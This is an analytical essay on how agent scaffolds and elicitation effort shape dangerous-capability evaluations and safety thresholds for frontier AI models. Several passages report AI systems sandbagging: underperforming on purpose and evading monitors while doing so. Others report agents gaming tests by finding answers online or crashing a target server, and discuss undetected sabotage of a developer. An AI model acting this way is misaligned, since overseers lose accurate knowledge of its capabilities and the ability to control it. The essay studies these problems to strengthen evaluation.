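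The arrangement was not fully independent. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because METR had received sensitive information. METR also accepted, without verification, OpenAI's assurances that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. Even so, launch scores reported only by the developer have had no comparable outside check.

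Results from outside tests sometimes differ from one another and from the developer's. thezvi notes that UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the cyber frontier, while Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's test of recent Chrome flaws showed a large gain. The three tests contain different tasks, and Irregular's individual challenges left little room for improvement where GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100%. Scaffold differences might contribute, but the differing results alone don't show that any evaluator tried less hard.

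### Criticism and replies

XBOW made the most direct commercial criticism, claiming that OpenAI's tests had missed much of GPT-5's hacking ability. OpenAI had called those results probable lower bounds, so the two companies disagreed mainly about how much the results understated that ability. Irregular's later use of several scaffolds addresses part of the problem, since a single unsuitable agent no longer determines the result.

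In his commentary on the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's five self-improvement tests give a very good picture on their own, but considers them good enough when combined with broad experience from internal use. He would also like OpenAI to be more curious about scores that fell. A lower score could come from the model, or just as easily from a prompt or scaffold that suited the previous model better. In *PaperBench*, for example, a new loop helped o1 and hurt Claude.

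thezvi's sharper criticism concerns biology. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, another evaluator, found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts judged the new model weak at thinking up threats. thezvi's preferred explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The results could also differ because the tests measure different skills.

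The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that OpenAI used to judge whether a model had reached a threshold from "additional informational assessments". Going by the section numbers that thezvi cites, the Sequitur and SecureBio results are in the second group. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, such as not controlling how outsiders design their tests. But it means that the decision in biology rests mainly on OpenAI's own elicitation, even when an outsider finds the model more capable.

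Even the best scaffold might not reveal an ability that a model hides by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's Astra card gives reason to check for this, reporting that the model could avoid detection when it sandbagged in adversarial tests. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. The results therefore show that the model can sandbag, but not that it tends to. METR found no sign of sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results, although it called its evidence weak.

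OpenAI also corrects set-up mistakes after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. A developer that looks for such errors in a cyber or autonomy test might likewise find spurious failures. Public correction partly answers the critics, but it helps only when someone notices that a result is wrong.

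### Why effort might differ

Commercial incentive is probably a good explanation for 2025, when coding vendors competed openly on SWE-bench Verified. It explains cyber tests less well now that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell cyber versions of their models. A high exploit score can attract security customers, but it can also bring restrictions that make a product less useful. OpenAI tightened its defaults for GPT-6.2 and concedes that the models help less than GPT-6 Astra with permitted cyber work, according to Infobae. Vendors therefore have commercial reasons to want either a high or a low score, and OpenAI still announced the Critical rating.

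Developers have a much weaker commercial reason to seek a high score on self-replication than on coding, because customers have little use for an agent that can copy its own weights to another company's computers. A gap between coding and replication scaffolds could therefore develop even if no developer tried to keep a risk score low.

Some evaluators use generic scaffolds to make models comparable. UK AISI keeps a simple agent so that it can compare models over time, and OpenAI gave fair comparison as its reason for the generic computer-use harness. But OpenAI doesn't keep all its tests fixed. It reported FrontierCode 1.1 for GPT-6 Astra and, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), FrontierCode 2.0 for GPT-6.2 about eleven weeks later. An evaluator can also run both a fixed scaffold to track the trend and a tuned one to measure the maximum,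 so the need for comparability doesn't justify omitting the tuned run.

The price of computing explains little at a large developer. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, OpenAI's jailbreak search would have cost about the same as 4,200 of GPT-6.2 Astra's median runs on Zero Energy. Skilled staff and time before a launch are likely to be scarcer. A team that receives the model shortly before release can't repeat a measurement like METR's for many scaffolds.

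Separate teams could produce the same difference in quality without intending to. Engineers who maintain a coding agent see its failures every day and have customers asking for repairs, while a safety team may run its agent intensively for a few weeks around each launch. OpenAI's use of Codex tasks in its safety tests suggests that the two sides share at least some tools, but it doesn't show how they share engineers.

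The best-supported explanation for using simple scaffolds in 2026 is that they are often good enough. Opus 5 resolved 97% of SWE-bench Verified with a bare shell, and METR measured no gain from Claude Code or Codex. This explanation is strongest for tests on which models score near the maximum, and much weaker for ExploitGym and FrontierCyber. Astra failed more than half the tasks in ExploitGym, where a cyber-trained version did better, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed nine in ten in FrontierCyber.

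## What a scaffold gap means for a safety threshold

Developers attach safeguards to capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and use test scores to help judge whether a model has reached one. A better scaffold affects that judgement only if it could move the model across a threshold. Evaluators also use scores to rank models and to predict how well they will perform for customers, and a scaffold that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

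### Matching the scaffold to the question

To compare models, an evaluator should run them all in one fixed scaffold. To learn what users will get, the evaluator needs the scaffold that users will have, with its usual prompts, tools and protections. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the users' scaffold for leaderboards meant to predict typical performance. To find a model's maximum capability, they advise running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

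A safety decision needs a narrower version of that maximum, which is what a capable adversary could get with realistic effort. How much effort is realistic depends on the adversary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other covers models that could replace scarce world-class expertise for a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A few days of prompt writing in a public agent might be a fair test of what amateurs could do, but a well-funded team could spend months working on a scaffold.

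An adversary may not have to build a scaffold, because one that a developer meant to keep private may leak. Gundlach and colleagues note that the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March. A leaked scaffold that works well with many models could make all of them more capable at once, while one fitted closely to a single model is much less useful without that model. METR found no gain from Claude Code for Opus 4.5, so this leak probably added little on tasks like METR's.

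The choice of scaffold may matter less in tests of how a model behaves than in tests of what it can do. Starace cites a study by Gringras (2026) that compared six leading models in four deployment set-ups on safety benchmarks. Across 62,808 observations, it found only small scaffold effects when the test format stayed the same. OpenAI's automatic review in Codex had a much larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate, but OpenAI designed that review to stop bad actions. Evaluators therefore have to include such protections when estimating how users will fare, and leave them out when estimating what someone who stole the model could do.

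### The case for one simple scaffold

A simple scaffold is easy to publish and rerun. If nobody has tuned it to the test, it is also less likely to produce a score that holds only for those tasks. Its main advantage, though, is comparability. Write the score of model *m* in scaffold *s* as

B(m, s) = μ + a(m) + b(s) + c(m, s),

where μ is the overall average, *a* is the model's general strength, *b* is the scaffold's general quality and *c* is how well the two fit together. If two models run in the same scaffold, the difference between their scores is

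a(m₁) − a(m₂) + c(m₁, s) − c(m₂, s).

A scaffold's general quality cancels out when models are compared, so even a mediocre loop can rank them fairly unless it fits some models better than others. In *PaperBench*, changing the loop reversed the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but their averages over both loops were 18.6% and 18.8%. Almost all of the difference between them in either loop therefore came from fit.

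Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold as one of two valid ways to compare models, but point out that the ranking holds only for that scaffold. They report that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the standard scaffold for SWE-Bench Pro. Adding a search helper raised scores by just over two points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A lead of a point or two in a fixed scaffold is therefore weak evidence that one model is better in general.

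Their other valid method is to run every model in every scaffold and report how much scores vary between models, how much they vary between scaffolds, and how often the ranking changes. This grid shows directly how well each model fits each scaffold, but the number of runs grows with the number of models times the number of scaffolds. Starace's grid called for 6,255 runs.

A fixed scaffold can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues observe that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, instead of removing them. A trend measured with a fixed scaffold will understate progress if new models suit it less well than their predecessors did, and overstate progress if developers train new models on similar scaffolds.

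These problems are manageable for a ranking but more serious for a claim of inability, which requires an evaluator to rule out every scaffold that a relevant adversary could build. A failure in one simple loop rules out only that loop, and nobody can test every alternative. The best available evidence is that several different scaffolds failed after serious tuning, and that the transcripts show the model lacking a skill rather than stopping early or misusing a tool.

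### The same ten points, near and far

UK AISI raised a cyber score by nearly ten points with two weeks of scaffold work. The following example uses invented thresholds and an assumed rate of progress to show how a gain of that size could affect a decision.

Suppose a better scaffold raises a model's success rate on tasks at its time horizon from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds. Suppose also that each doubling of task length lowers success by 0.6 in log-odds, which is close to METR's slope for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The horizon then grows by 0.41/0.6 ≈ 0.68 doublings, or a factor of about 1.6, the same as in the earlier calculation for that model. If horizons double every four months, ordinary progress in models would produce the same gain in about 2.7 months.

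Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours, a working week. The table shows three models and how long their successors would take to reach that threshold.

| Measured horizon | Horizon with the better scaffold | Time to 40 hours, as measured | Time to 40 hours with the better scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3.2 hours | 17.3 months | 14.6 months |
| 10 hours | 16 hours | 8.0 months | 5.3 months |
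| 30 hours | 48 hours | 1.7 months | already past it |

The choice of scaffold doesn't change the decision for the two-hour model. The developer can release it without the extra safeguards and has more than a year to prepare them. But for the 30-hour model, testing with the weaker scaffold leads to the wrong decision.

The result depends on the assumed slope. At 0.4 per doubling, the same ten-point gain would double the horizon, which is equivalent to four months of progress. At 0.9, it would lengthen the horizon by a factor of less than 1.4, equivalent to under two months. The size of the scaffold gap matters more than the slope. At a slope of 0.6, a gain as large as the 29-point gap that Pimpale and colleagues found in coding would lengthen the horizon about fourfold, equivalent to eight months.

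Measurement error adds to the problem. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was roughly twice the central estimate. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, and a better scaffold could lengthen it by a factor of 1.6, the model might reach 3.2 times its measured horizon. To rule out 40 hours, the developer would need a measurement below 12.5 hours. More tasks and runs would reduce the measurement error but not the scaffold gap, because a weak scaffold biases every run in the same direction.

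In 2024, Anthropic relied on its models being far from its safety thresholds. That October, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason in steps, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee on its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected this in an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that under-elicitation had been significant but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that even better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This argument was reasonable for models in the position of the two-hour model above, but it gets weaker with every release.

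By February 2026 Anthropic could rely less comfortably on its models being far below its threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer that takes precautions before it is sure a model has crossed a threshold depends less on the quality of its scaffold.

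### Elicitation in current rules

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version, also voluntary, does not fix in advance which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in detail, and recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

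Because of this flexibility, a benchmark score may not settle whether a threshold has been met. The threshold for AI research counts as met if, among other things, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that the company said in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. A better scaffold in the tests of Mythos 5.2 could have changed the judgment about that model without changing the company's decision that it had met the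 threshold.

For the risk that an AI system might sabotage its developer, the policy still expects the early safety case to rely heavily on limits to what models can do. It also lists assessments showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody notices. Those assessments would need strong elicitation, because sabotage that fails in a poor scaffold might succeed with the tools the company's own researchers use.

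The European Commission describes its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, with a safety chapter that applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The methods it lists include changing the scaffold, the tools and the computing power available during the test.

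At a minimum, the Code requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario and the expected use of the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools. Expected use includes products that a signatory plans or is considering, and known products built on similar models if it can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A single generic agent loop would therefore meet the requirement only if it were as good as what users and attackers have.

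The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that lower scores. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That is about twice as long as UK AISI spent on its cyber scaffold, although the 20 days must also cover designing, running and analysing the tests.

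Two provisions of the Code allow for weak scaffolds. Companies may run lighter tests during development that need not meet the elicitation standard, and a poor scaffold in those tests could delay a fuller assessment until the one required before release. A model can also be exempt from independent outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that it scores no higher than the older model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences. If the benchmark's scaffold suits the older model better, the new one could look weaker than it is and meet this condition when it shouldn't. The Code calls for a margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, which should include this one.

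"State of the art" is also hard to define where no strong public scaffold exists. A regulator can compare a company's coding agent with dozens of others, but has much less to compare a self-replication agent with.

### Remedies and their costs

A developer could record how much engineering time it spends on scaffolds for launch scores and spend as much on its dangerous-capability tests. If autonomy, cyber and AI research each took three engineer-weeks, about the most that Kwa and colleagues spent on any model, three engineers could do the work within the 20 business days in the Code. But the same hours may elicit less in the dangerous-capability tests, since a coding team starts from a product customers have already helped debug. METR's distinction between spurious and real failures is a better guide than hours to how much work is enough.

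Careful tuning also takes time. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval allows better tests but also gives a model more time to improve between rounds.

Running several scaffolds takes more compute, but a large developer can easily afford it. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, a dozen runs in each of three scaffolds would cost about $6,000. The evaluator should use development tasks to choose the best scaffold, so that luck doesn't inflate the reported score.

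Taking the best score from several scaffolds can also reward cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records in 2025 and found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. In a test that asked for an exploit of a known software flaw, GPT-4o instead took the server down by sending it endless random data, which takes far less skill. A scaffold with wider internet access gives an agent more ways to find answers online, and a rule that picks the highest score would tend to select that scaffold.

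Real attackers have internet access, so testing an agent without it could hide genuine ability. Unpublished tasks avoid much of this problem because the agent can use the internet without finding the answers there, but they take more work to write and outsiders can't check them. CAISI had a language model search the transcripts for cheating and had people confirm each successful case, though it warns that the tool can still miss some.

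An evaluator who has already paid for long runs can plot scores against token budget at little extra cost, and the curve shows the score at the number of tokens an attacker might use. The curve is less exact if the scaffold tells the agent how much of its budget is left, as Epoch AI's does, because an agent with a smaller budget might have worked differently.

A safety margin protects against scaffolds that nobody has thought of yet, but it also means adding safeguards earlier. In the 40-hour example, a developer acting at 12.5 hours would add safeguards almost seven months before a model's measured horizon reached the threshold. If the worst-case assumption turned out to be wrong, customers would have lost useful functions for part of that time without any gain in safety.

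The right size for a margin is also hard to establish. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer". In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such buffers with confidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that one agent scaffold, LATS, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. If the two figures measure the same thing, a single scaffold could have used up the whole buffer.

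### What developers would need to disclose

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the scaffold is public. A claim of inability needs more than the scaffold's name, because readers also have to judge how hard the evaluator tried. A workable minimum would be:

| Item | What readers could judge from it |
|---|---|
| Scaffold and version, tools and network access | whether the agent had what an attacker would have, and whether it could look up answers |
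| Token, time and turn limits, and the share of runs that reached them | how many failures were unfinished attempts |
| Attempts per task, and how the evaluator selected an answer | whether the score is for one try or the best of several |
| Model version, active safeguards and number of refusals | whether the model lacked the skill or declined to use it |
| Who tuned the scaffold, for how long and on which tasks | how much effort went in, and whether the scaffold may fit only the test |
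| Every scaffold tried, with its score | how much the result depends on the choice |
| Findings from a review of transcripts | how many failures were spurious and how many successes were cheating |

An evaluator's logs already contain most of this, apart from the tuning time and the transcript review. The main objection to publishing it is that the full code of a good cyber agent would help attackers. A developer can avoid most of that risk by publishing the settings, the effort and the scores but not the code.

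Regulators and outside reviewers can see more. Under the European Commission's Code, companies must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed and aims to have independent experts review them. Five samples would probably reveal a scaffold that fails on most tasks, but a fault that affects one run in twenty would appear in a set of five only about 23% of the time.
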